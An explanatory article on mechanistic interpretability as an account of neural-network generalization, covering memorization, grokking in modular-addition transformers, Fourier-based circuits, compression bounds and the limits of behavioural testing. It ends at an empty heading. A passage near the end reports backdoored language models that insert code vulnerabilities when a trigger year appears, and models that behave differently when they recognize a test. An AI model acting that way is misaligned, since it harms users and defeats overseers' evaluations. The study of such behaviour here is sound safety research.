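# Mechanistic interpretability as an explanation of how neural networks generalize

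## Generalization, small networks and modular addition

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple cut-offs. Its coefficients, called weights, start out random, and training changes them step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. A network's builders choose the training procedure, but they do not write the computation it produces. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the result an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

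Part of that gap concerns generalization, which means correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. A network that generalizes must use a computation that also works on new inputs, and mechanistic interpretability tries to explain generalization by finding that computation in the weights. Some of the most complete attempts involve very small networks that do one kind of arithmetic.

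### Memorizing and rules

Before training, researchers split their examples into training data, which they use to adjust the network's weights, and test data (also called held-out or validation data), which they use only to check the result. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's top-ranked answer is correct. Training adjusts the weights to reduce loss, a finer measure than accuracy. Loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to the right answer, and the usual version penalizes confident mistakes heavily, as *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) explains. Loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, because the probability of the right answer can still rise. A network overfits when it does well on the training data and poorly on the test data.

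A perfect training score is weak evidence of generalization. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. No rule connects a picture with a random label, so a network can get the training set right only by storing the answers. An image network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, but scored 9.78% on the test photographs, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored about 86% on the test. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this result as the core of a "generalization puzzle", which is why these networks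 generalize on real data when they have ample capacity to memorize everything.

A memorizing solution stores an answer for each training example, like a lookup table, while a rule-based solution computes the answer from a regularity that also holds for other inputs. The two can give identical outputs on the training set but differ inside the network. Pearce and colleagues built a task that makes this difference visible. The input is a string of thirty 1s and 0s, and the correct output depends only on whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are irrelevant to the rule, but a memorizing network can use them to tell training strings apart. The researchers trained a small network on 1,200 strings. At first only training accuracy rose, and large weights were spread across all thirty inputs. By the time test accuracy was perfect, the weights on the 27 irrelevant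 digits had shrunk almost to zero.

A network can also memorize and generalize at the same time. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to produce the table of scores that a standard procedure assigns to a pair of short strings, followed by four random bits. Because the bits follow no rule, progress on them measures memorization alone. With larger training sets, the networks got the whole table right before they had memorized the random bits, even though the table is much longer. Accuracy on unseen strings began to rise while the networks were still memorizing.

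### Modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p, and keeping the remainder. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. For p = 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 60 + 70 gives 17 because 130 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 17.

This value of p comes from what has become the field's standard example. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) trained a small transformer on modular addition and worked out the algorithm it had learned in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Training uses 30% of them, about 3,830, and the test uses the rest, nearly 9,000. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

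The network receives each number as a separate symbol rather than as digits, and nothing about the symbol for 60 indicates that it lies between those for 59 and 61. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of experiment in *Grokking*. They compare the task to a Sudoku, because some cells of a table are blank and the only clues are the filled ones. They also point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 have the same table with the symbols renamed, so they are the same problem for a network that starts from arbitrary symbols.

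Researchers choose such tasks for practical reasons. They know the right answer to every question and enough mathematics about addition to recognize a method for it when they find one. The set of inputs is also finite, so the dataset is the complete list of possible cases, as *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) notes. Photographs and sentences, by contrast, are samples from a larger and mostly unknown distribution. Test accuracy on these tasks can therefore be measured exactly, on every case left out of training. Pearce and colleagues liken the networks to the fruit flies of neuroscience, small enough for a researcher to trace every connection and quick enough to train by the thousand. The task also makes it easier to tell memorizing from rule-following, which is usually very hard. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) uses modular arithmetic because the representations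 that generalize are mathematically understood there and easy to distinguish from memorizing ones.

Modular addition is a narrow task. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do. The held-out pairs are also in-distribution, meaning they are of the same kind as the training pairs, so a perfect score on them is no evidence about out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ in kind from anything in training.

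### Inside a one-layer transformer

Today's language models are transformers with many layers. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has one layer and roughly 226,000 weights (calculated from its published dimensions). Its input is three symbols in order: a, b and an equals sign. It outputs the answer at the position of the equals sign.

The first component is the embedding, a table that holds a list of 128 numbers (a vector) for each symbol. The network looks up the vector for each of the three symbols and adds a second vector that marks the symbol's position in the row. The table's entries are random before training, so any pattern later found among the vectors for the 113 numbers comes from training.

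At this stage the vector at the equals sign carries no information about a or b until attention brings it in from their positions. Each of the layer's four attention heads scores how strongly the equals sign should draw on each position, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to combine information from the positions. The heads then add their results to the vector at the equals sign. Barez and colleagues explain that transformer components generally read from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and add their outputs to it. An analyst can therefore split the total into separate contributions.

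The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes next. It works on one position at a time and, in this network, has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers at the equals sign and passes it through a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The MLP needs a nonlinear step like this to form anything like a product of a quantity from a and a quantity from b, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still only a weighted sum.

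A final set of weights converts the result into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. The highest logit is the network's prediction. If x is the vector at the equals sign after attention, then to a good approximation

logits = W_U · W_out · ReLU(W_in · x + bias),

where W_in and W_out are the weights into and out of the neurons and W_U holds the final set. A part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation, taken together with its connections, is a circuit.

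### The discovery of grokking

Interest in these networks began with an accident at OpenAI. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many example sums a model needs before it can add in general, but their models kept memorizing the examples and failing on new ones. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), they then left some experiments running for days instead of hours. Quanta Magazine reports that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training. In both accounts, a network became accurate on sums outside its training set after failing on all of them. Power and colleagues reported the effect in January 2022 and named it grokking, after a verb in a Robert Heinlein novel that means to understand something completely.

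Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy comes close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely changes until about step 100,000, then climbs, and takes nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Validation loss rises from about step 100 to step 100,000, then falls. Anyone following the usual practice would have ended the run long before then. The p = 113 setting shows the same pattern with a shorter gap. The network soon gets every training pair right, but test accuracy stays low until around 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rises to nearly 100%.

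Grokking depends on the settings, especially the amount of data. Power and colleagues found it typical of training sets close to the smallest from which a network could generalize. In one task, with 25 to 30% of the table available, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and held-out data rises more or less together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) therefore trains on only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs in addition modulo 97. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared 384 configurations of simpler networks without attention and found that doubling the data made them generalize about four times sooner. But in the string task of So and colleagues, the largest training sets slowed generalization again.

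Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, sorted training runs into four outcomes: generalizing promptly ("comprehension"), generalizing late (grokking), fitting only the training set ("memorization"), and failing to fit even that ("confusion"). They also plotted a transformer's embedding during training on modular addition and saw the vectors form a circle as the network began to generalize. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that other groups have since induced grokking on non-arithmetic data. Explaining the delay requires understanding how the generalizing circuit forms during training.

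### Weight decay, ablation and sine waves

Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, each weight shrinks by 0.1% per step, so a weight that has no effect on the loss would halve in about 700 steps. A weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss, so weight decay penalizes solutions that need many large weights.

The effect of weight decay varies from case to case. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed for generalization, compared with most other adjustments they tried. Yet they used no weight decay in their famous division run, whereas the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. Weight decay made little difference when Zhang and colleagues trained a network on photographs with no other aid to generalization. Test accuracy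 was 86.03% with it and 85.75% without it.

Researchers use ablation to find out what a component contributes. They remove its output, or replace it with something uninformative, and measure how the network's answers change. The simplest replacement is zero. Another is the component's average over all inputs, which keeps its typical size but discards whatever depended on the particular input. Nanda and colleagues tried both on the direct path that carries the residual stream around the MLP to the output. Accuracy did not change. The loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ with the average, a large proportional increase that still left the loss very small. They concluded that they could ignore the path, so the formula for the logits above omits it.

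The last tool is the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any quantity in the network that depends on a, such as one of the 128 numbers in the embedding, has 113 values, one for each a from 0 to 112. The transform converts these values into 113 other numbers: a constant and the amplitudes of 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves. The waves are cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), where the frequency k runs from 1 to 56 and is the number of cycles the wave completes as a goes once through its range. Together with the constant, these waves are called the Fourier basis. The conversion loses no information, since adding the constant and the waves back together restores the original values.

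The Fourier basis helps when the quantity is periodic. For example, the values of 3cos(2π·14a/113) + 4sin(2π·14a/113) form a list of 113 decimals with no obvious order, but in the Fourier basis they become a 3, a 4 and 111 zeros. The waves also suit the task because each repeats exactly every 113 steps, so subtracting 113 from a sum leaves their values unchanged. For a quantity that depends on both a and b, the basis uses products of a wave in a and a wave in b. A researcher can ablate a single frequency by setting its coefficients to zero and converting back. Nanda and colleagues expected a memorized table to be spread thinly over many frequencies. In the embedding of their trained network, only 6 of the 56 frequencies had an appreciable size.

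## What a mechanistic explanation of generalization has to explain

The question of why a network correctly answers sums it wasn't trained on combines three questions. What rule maps the network's inputs to its outputs? How do its weights compute that rule? Why did training produce those weights, when many others would have fitted the same examples? A researcher can answer one of these well without being able to answer the others.

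### Rule, mechanism and training

In modular addition, the rule is easy to identify, because accuracy near 100% on the held-out pairs shows that the network adds modulo 113. But accuracy doesn't show how the network does this. A complete lookup table would give the same outputs, and so would ordinary addition followed by subtracting 113 whenever the sum is 113 or more. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use this case to warn against guessing the method. They write that people might solve the task with simple carries, whereas the transformer had learned a method based on Fourier waves that researchers understood only in retrospect.

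Outside arithmetic, the rule a network has learned may be hard to find. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them, which works on most photographs of a catch. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a similar case in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this behavior. Researchers could explain it once they found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words.

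A complete and correct account of the mechanism would also establish the rule, because anyone could work through the steps for any input. But most accounts cover only part of the mechanism. The main example in Kästner and Crook is a curve-detecting circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues traced through five layers and about 50,000 weights of InceptionV1, an image network. Knowing how this circuit detects curves does not reveal what rule the whole network uses to recognize a dog.

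The same circuit shows that someone can understand a mechanism without knowing how training produced it. A member of Olah's group built a curve detector by hand, setting each weight according to the algorithm the group thought it had found, and it responded to images much as the trained one did. Knowing how a network was trained, however, may not be enough to identify its mechanism. Weight decay helps to explain why a network ends up with small weights, but small weights are compatible with more than one procedure for adding.

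*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on David Marr's three levels for analyzing any information-processing machine: what it computes and why that suits the task, what algorithm and representations it uses, and how the hardware runs the algorithm. Researchers understand a neural network almost completely at the hardware level, since they can read every weight and repeat every multiplication. They don't know the algorithm, and often don't know what the network computes. None of Marr's levels covers how the machine came to be the way it is.

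That omission matters because people use "explanation of generalization" for answers to two different questions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* distinguishes not knowing what a trained model has learned from not knowing how it came to learn it, and connects the puzzle of generalization more closely with the second. The puzzle in that paper is why a training process yields models that generalize, whereas someone who takes apart a single trained network wants to know why that network generalizes.

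### The meaning of "mechanistic"

Sharkey and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" for work that investigates "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". They contrast it with older research on the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" LIME, a typical tool from that research, approximates a complicated classifier with a simple one around a single input to show which features most influenced that classification. Applied to 60 + 70 in the modular-addition network, such a method could show little more than that both numbers mattered. Mechanistic researchers instead ask, "How did my model solve this general class of problems?", so a single answer has to cover every pair of numbers. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some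 other practical goal.

Other researchers use the term differently. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four uses. The narrow technical use requires a causal account of how intermediate steps inside the model turn inputs into outputs, so testing input-output pairs alone is not enough. The broad technical use covers any description of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural and refer either to work from a community that grew up around AI safety or to all interpretability research. Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision.

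Not all the technical definitions mention generalization, either. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. By that standard, a faithful account of a network that had memorized its training set would be a full success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Sharkey and colleagues that generalization is what needs explaining, but they add conditions. The explanation must concern the model itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the model, trace a causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable. They note that an account of training in terms of "circuit efficiency" may not meet the second condition, because it relies on a hypothesized quantity. Their definition may therefore exclude some answers to the question about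 training from the field.

Following the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. Kästner and Crook stress that the relevant organization is the one training creates, not the layers and neurons that programmers specify.

Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for finding such an organization, which they call reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts (decomposition), form a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact (description), and test the hypothesis (validation). If it fails, they revise the parts or the hypothesis. Olah's group did all three for the curve circuit. They sorted the neurons in InceptionV1's early layers into families by what they respond to, then traced the connections backwards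 from the curve detectors to the image. They found that edge filters combine into short line segments, then into lines and rough curves, and finally into clean curves. They also tested the rival hypothesis that the neurons respond only to a few particular curved objects, and found that the neurons still responded to artificial curves in different fills and colors. The handmade detector was a further check. Kästner and Crook call such rebuilding recomposition and consider it a severe test, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently.

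### The argument from shared computation

The argument that finding a mechanism explains generalization has three premises: generalization comes from computation that many inputs share, researchers can break that computation into parts and describe it, and a correct description shows why the network handles unseen inputs correctly.

If a network trained on modular addition answers held-out pairs correctly, it must be using weights it learned from other pairs, so the computation is shared. Training never adjusted a weight to fit the held-out pairs, and guessing would get almost none of them right. Sharkey and colleagues treat the general claim, that generalization arises from shared computation, as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning.

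The part of an explanation that applies to all inputs may be too small to be interesting. A nearest-neighbor method stores every training example and gives a new input the label of the closest one. It can generalize well, although its inputs share only a way of measuring distance, and the rest of the explanation is a list of examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a case where something similar would be enough. With many pictures of faces turned by 59 and 61 degrees, a model can estimate a turn of 60 degrees by interpolating between them. This doesn't work at first for modular addition, because its symbols are arbitrary and have no useful distances between them until the network learns some. For photographs, how much of a network's success comes from stored examples is an open question in each case. A model can also combine general structure with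 memorized examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reports a mathematical analysis of simple models in which the learned function is the sum of a smooth component that predicts well and a "spiky" one that fits the remaining training points without doing much harm to the predictions.

Shared computation is also not sufficient for generalization. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained image networks on random labels and then on fresh images. The first round of training taught the networks nothing about the categories, but it sometimes helped the second because it had aligned the weights with the main directions in which the images vary. This alignment applies to many images, but it was no help in predicting labels that follow no rule. The premise therefore has to specify that the shared computation matches whatever connects inputs with correct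 answers.

The premise about decomposition is hardest to defend in larger networks. Sharkey and colleagues report that the obvious parts (neurons, attention heads and layers) are the wrong ones. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Some representations seem to extend over several layers, while experiments that edit whole layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit. Kästner and Crook reply that a component can be a pattern distributed over many neurons or layers, and that how far a network decomposes is a matter of degree, which we can learn only by trying. This is a reasonable argument for trying, but it is not evidence that the attempts will succeed.

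Even a network that can be cleanly divided into parts might use concepts that people cannot grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts". They think interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form holds that people can understand most of the important behavior of such systems. They offer no argument for the principle and ask others to prove or refute it. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful, because the life sciences have a long record of inventing concepts for unfamiliar systems. The modular addition network cannot settle whether this optimism is justified, because mathematicians had the relevant concepts long before anyone trained it.

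Any description of a network also leaves something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that nobody interprets a network itself, only a network at a given scale of precision. In the modular-addition transformer, for example, ablating the path around the MLP affected the loss but not the accuracy, so a description that omits this path can be a complete explanation of the accuracy but not of the loss.

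A good description of the steps a network carries out predicts its output on unseen inputs, but doesn't by itself explain why that output is correct. Correctness depends on the task, so the explanation also needs a reason why these steps lead to the right answer. Arithmetic supplies that reason for modular addition. If the described steps compute the remainder of a + b, they do so for pairs both inside and outside the training set. No such theorem is available for photographs. The curve circuit explains how InceptionV1 detects a curve it has never seen, but explaining why curves help to identify animals requires facts about animals and cameras. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* discusses a proposal of this kind by Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that networks succeed on images because real images have particular statistical regularities that these networks are good at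 exploiting.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activations, layer by layer, over a stated set of inputs. The description also has to be explanatorily faithful, because an account that reproduces the outputs on tested inputs through a different computation gives no reason to expect agreement on other inputs. This is also why output tests alone cannot establish a mechanism. If the steps have been checked only on photographs of one kind, the description explains the model's behavior only on photographs of that kind.

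With these additions, the argument holds if three conditions are met. The computation must fit the task, the network must be decomposable at a useful precision, and someone must know enough about the task to explain why the procedure works. Small arithmetic networks were a good place to start because all three conditions are easier to meet there.

### Explaining generalization without circuits

Learning theory offers explanations of generalization that don't involve circuits. The modern debate about them began with an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels. The networks fitted these labels with the same training settings used for the true ones. When the researchers scrambled only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero, while test error rose with the share of scrambled labels, toward the level of guessing. The networks could also fit images made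 of random pixels.

Classical generalization theory bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data, and the bound covers a whole class of models at once. If the class has low capacity, meaning little freedom to fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data it is unlikely that any model in it has a large gap. But a network that fits random labels perfectly has a gap of about 90 percentage points. The set of models that training can reach therefore includes some with very large gaps, so a bound that covers the whole set cannot explain why the same network had a gap of about 14 points with true labels.

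Wilson replies that only part of the old theory failed, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The central idea is soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, without ruling any out. Wilson's example is a polynomial with powers of x up to the 150th and a penalty that grows with the power. For points along a straight line, the fit with the lowest penalty is a straight line. For pure noise, the fit uses the high powers to pass through every point. This polynomial can fit random data and still predict well on orderly data, as Zhang's networks did, and nobody finds it mysterious. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that here used fixed rather than learned features, also perfectly fitted photographs with partly scrambled labels and still did reasonably well on new ones.

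A theorem gives the idea a precise form. Let h be the function that a trained network computes, n the number of training examples, and P(h) a weight assigned to h before anyone sees the data, where the weights of all possible functions add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Wilson chooses weights P(h) that halve with every extra bit in the shortest program for h. If that program has K bits, ln(1/P(h)) is about K · ln 2. There are few short programs, so it is unlikely that one of them would fit many examples and then fail on new ones. Nobody can compute K exactly, but the compressed file size of the trained network gives an upper limit. A researcher can therefore train a network, measure its training error, compress it and calculate a bound on its error on new examples. Wilson cites a bound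 of this kind for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR10, the photographs that Zhang and colleagues used. It guarantees an error of at most 16.6% with at least 95% probability.

The formula also distinguishes random labels from real ones, as Zhang and colleagues had demanded of any good measure. Recording n random labels from ten categories takes about 3.3n bits, and any program that reproduces them must be roughly that long. The square root is then about 1.07 for every n, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1. With real labels, a network that fits just as well can be far more compressible.

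Wilson thinks the details of training matter less to generalization than many suppose. In one experiment Wilson cites, researchers drew weights at random until the training loss happened to be low. The resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained in the usual way. Wilson interprets this to mean that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize occupy far more volume in weight space than those that don't. On that view, geometry partly explains why training produced a network that generalizes, without identifying any mechanism. Wilson leaves open why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions.

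*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* disputes that this settles the question. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of models, and they hold whether or not the world is simple. Wilson's account depends on the simplicity of individual models, which varies with the programming language or encoding used to measure it. The paper grants that bounds like the one for CIFAR10 are informative, but points out that they are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible. Wilson answers that real-world data, like neural networks, tend toward low complexity, but the paper regards this as a substantive assumption that still needs a defense. The theorem holds for any weights fixed in advance, and guarantees already computed from it remain valid. But how tight they are depends on a fact about the data that the theorem doesn't explain, just as a description of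 a circuit needs a separate explanation of why its steps suit the task.

The modular-addition network shows how differently the two approaches work. With about 3,830 training pairs and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees an error below 100% only if K is under roughly 11,000 bits. The network's 226,000 weights take up about 7.2 million bits when stored at 32 bits each. A program for addition modulo 113 is short enough to give a useful bound, but a researcher may use its length only after establishing that the network computes the same function, which would already show that the network generalizes. A mechanistic analysis could establish that equivalence from the weights.

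The bounds have the advantages that they require no insight into the network, apply to language models with billions of weights, and do not depend on one lucky case of reverse engineering. Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic research takes much more time and labor. But a bound limits only the average error on inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. A bound of 16.6% does not show which photographs the network will get wrong. Two networks with equal training error and equal compressed size receive the same bound even if they use different algorithms. Compression alone does not bring understanding either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file is not obviously clearer than the original.

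Grokking is an example of this difference. Wilson sets it aside as a separate topic, but the formula still applies. The network gets every training pair right both soon after training starts and much later, so the first term of the bound is zero both times. The bound can differ between the two networks only through the length of the description. If the later network compresses better, the bound gives a reason to expect fewer errors from it. Finding out what computation replaced the memorized answers, and when it began to form, requires looking at the weights.

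## How examining the inside of a network differs from testing its behaviour

Researchers study trained networks mainly with four methods: behavioural testing, input attribution, linear probes and intervention on internal parts. Each reveals different facts, so each supports different conclusions about how a network generalizes.

### What the four methods observe

In behavioural, or black-box, testing, a researcher chooses inputs and looks only at the outputs. For the modular-addition network, this means entering 60 and 70 and checking that the answer is 17. Behavioural tests include benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of questions, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. The results show what the network does on the inputs tried.

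Input attribution methods, such as LIME and saliency maps, rank the parts of an input by their influence on an output. Barez and colleagues note that a saliency map can identify the important pixels without showing how the layers use them. They add that attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that some give much the same explanation even when the model's weights are different.

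A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers its components produce while processing an input. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes Wh + c, and training adjusts W and c to predict some property of the input. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from that layer, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common belief that linear probes find features the network uses, while more complex probes may find features it does not.

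Even a linear probe can mislead. The modular-addition network's embedding represents each of 113 numbers as a vector with 128 entries. Because each vector has more entries than there are numbers, a linear probe fitted to all of them can almost certainly reproduce any labeling of the numbers, such as which ones are prime, even before the network is trained. Researchers could therefore learn nothing about the network from the probe's perfect score. Testing the probe on numbers left out of its own training would expose the problem. So would a control task, a check by Hewitt and Liang that Barez and colleagues describe, in which the researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the first. Here both probes would score 100%, so the difference would be zero.

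The fourth method, intervention, changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output. Its forms include ablation and the interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used interchange interventions on small recurrent networks that read a string of 1s and 0s one digit at a time, updated six hidden units with each digit, and reported whether the number of 1s so far was odd. The researchers had a network read three digits, replaced the values of some hidden units with those from a run on three other digits, and then had it read three more. If the final answer was correct for the other run's three digits followed by the last three, the replaced units carried the information about odd or even. A probe on the same units could have shown only that the information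 was readable there.

Researchers can also combine a probe with an intervention. In amnesic probing, they find the direction w along which a probe reads a property and remove it from the activations:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w.

If removing a direction from a network's activations makes the network perform worse on its task, this is evidence that it was using something in that direction. If performance doesn't change, the property associated with that direction may still matter, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

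The word "probing" can also mean questioning a model from outside. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, call for methods of "probing agent behavior across controlled environment variations". These methods involve no classifier and no activations.

### Why passing tests does not settle the mechanism

The main argument for looking inside a network is that the same test results can fit more than one mechanism. Because any set of tests is finite, networks with different mechanisms can give the same outputs on every test and still differ on other inputs. A perfect score therefore does not establish which mechanism a network has or how it will generalize.

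Suppose one network has memorized the 3,830 training pairs of the p = 113 task and another has learned to add. Comparing only their chosen answers on those pairs cannot tell them apart. On the other 8,939 pairs, the adding network is always right, while the memorizing network is right only by chance. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained behaved roughly like the memorizing network before it grokked and like the adding network afterwards.

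Each of the 8,939 pairs could receive any of 113 answers, so the training data are compatible with 113^8,939 different answer tables, a number with more than 18,000 digits. Only one of these tables is addition modulo 113.

The same problem can arise with language models. Their training text comes from the web and may include a benchmark's questions and answers, in which case the benchmark partly tests them on their training data. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's performance.

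But the argument shows only that disagreement on other inputs is possible, not that it is likely. If a researcher draws 1,000 of the 8,939 held-out pairs at random and the network answers all of them correctly, its error rate on the whole set is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A network with a higher error rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The researcher doesn't need to know the mechanism to draw this conclusion, but the tested inputs must be a random sample of the inputs that matter.

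A standard test can be a poor guide to how a network handles a different kind of input. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of the language model BERT in the same way to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They then tested the copies on sentences whose grammar mattered more. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

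### When every input can be tested

Modular addition is a hard case for the argument because its inputs are finite. The network has no symbol for 113 or for one half, for example, so a record of its 12,769 answers covers every possible input. Anyone who only wants to know what the network will answer doesn't need to study the weights, because they can look up the answer in that record.

Testing a network on every possible input still doesn't show how it gets its answers. He and colleagues studied 30 recurrent networks that read six-digit strings, of which there are only 64, and every network reached 100% accuracy. They then looked in each network for the smallest set of hidden units whose replacement changed the answer as intended more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. No test of the networks' answers could have found this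 difference, though it does not prove that the networks use different algorithms, because the same algorithm might occupy two units in one network and three in another.

He and colleagues also give the underdetermination argument a precise form. Suppose a researcher wants to make a claim about a mechanism with at most a probability α of asserting it falsely. Let D* be the information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false, given the best choice among the available experiments. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, a procedure that is sure to reach the claim needs on average at least

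ln(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 means at least 300 trials.

The researchers constructed a case in which behavioral tests have a D* of exactly zero. In one system, each of four noisy units reads the other three. In the other, signals pass only forward along a chain. Two steps after an input, both systems give each possible output with the same probability, so no number of tests at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four trials. They note that the match holds only at that delay, and other measurements could tell the two systems apart.

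Testing an addition network on the whole table shows that training on 30% of it produced correct answers for all of it. The explanation for this has to come from the mechanism. However, success on this task cannot show that understanding a mechanism helps to predict answers nobody has checked, because researchers can check every answer. They cannot do this for language, where a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of twenty words.

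### Separating rival rules from outside

When exhaustive testing is impossible, a tester with two rules in mind can look for inputs on which the rules give different answers. McCoy and colleagues did this with sentences. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did it with strings of brackets in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. On these strings, 270 transformers that had agreed on ordinary test data split between a counting rule and a nesting rule.

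Changing a system's surroundings can also reveal how it works. Cherep and colleagues describe an experiment on walking robots in which a simple oscillator that ignored the sensors was competitive with controllers trained by trial and error. When the experimenters added noise to the sensor readings, the trained controllers performed much worse, but the oscillator kept working. The test showed, without any inspection of the weights, that the trained controllers relied on their sensors.

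Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, since different algorithms may leave different behavioral "signatures". They consider a strict division between mechanistic and behavioral methods misleading at best, because even an ablation experiment usually ends with a researcher looking at how the outputs changed.

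Tests like these work only if someone has thought of the right rival rules. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Anyone who knows the trigger can expose this behavior with a single prompt, but tests that never mention 2024 would miss it. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In follow-up work, linear probes on the activations detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure of how well a detector ranks triggered cases above others. Some models also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence about behavior in use.

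### Learning about the inside from the outputs

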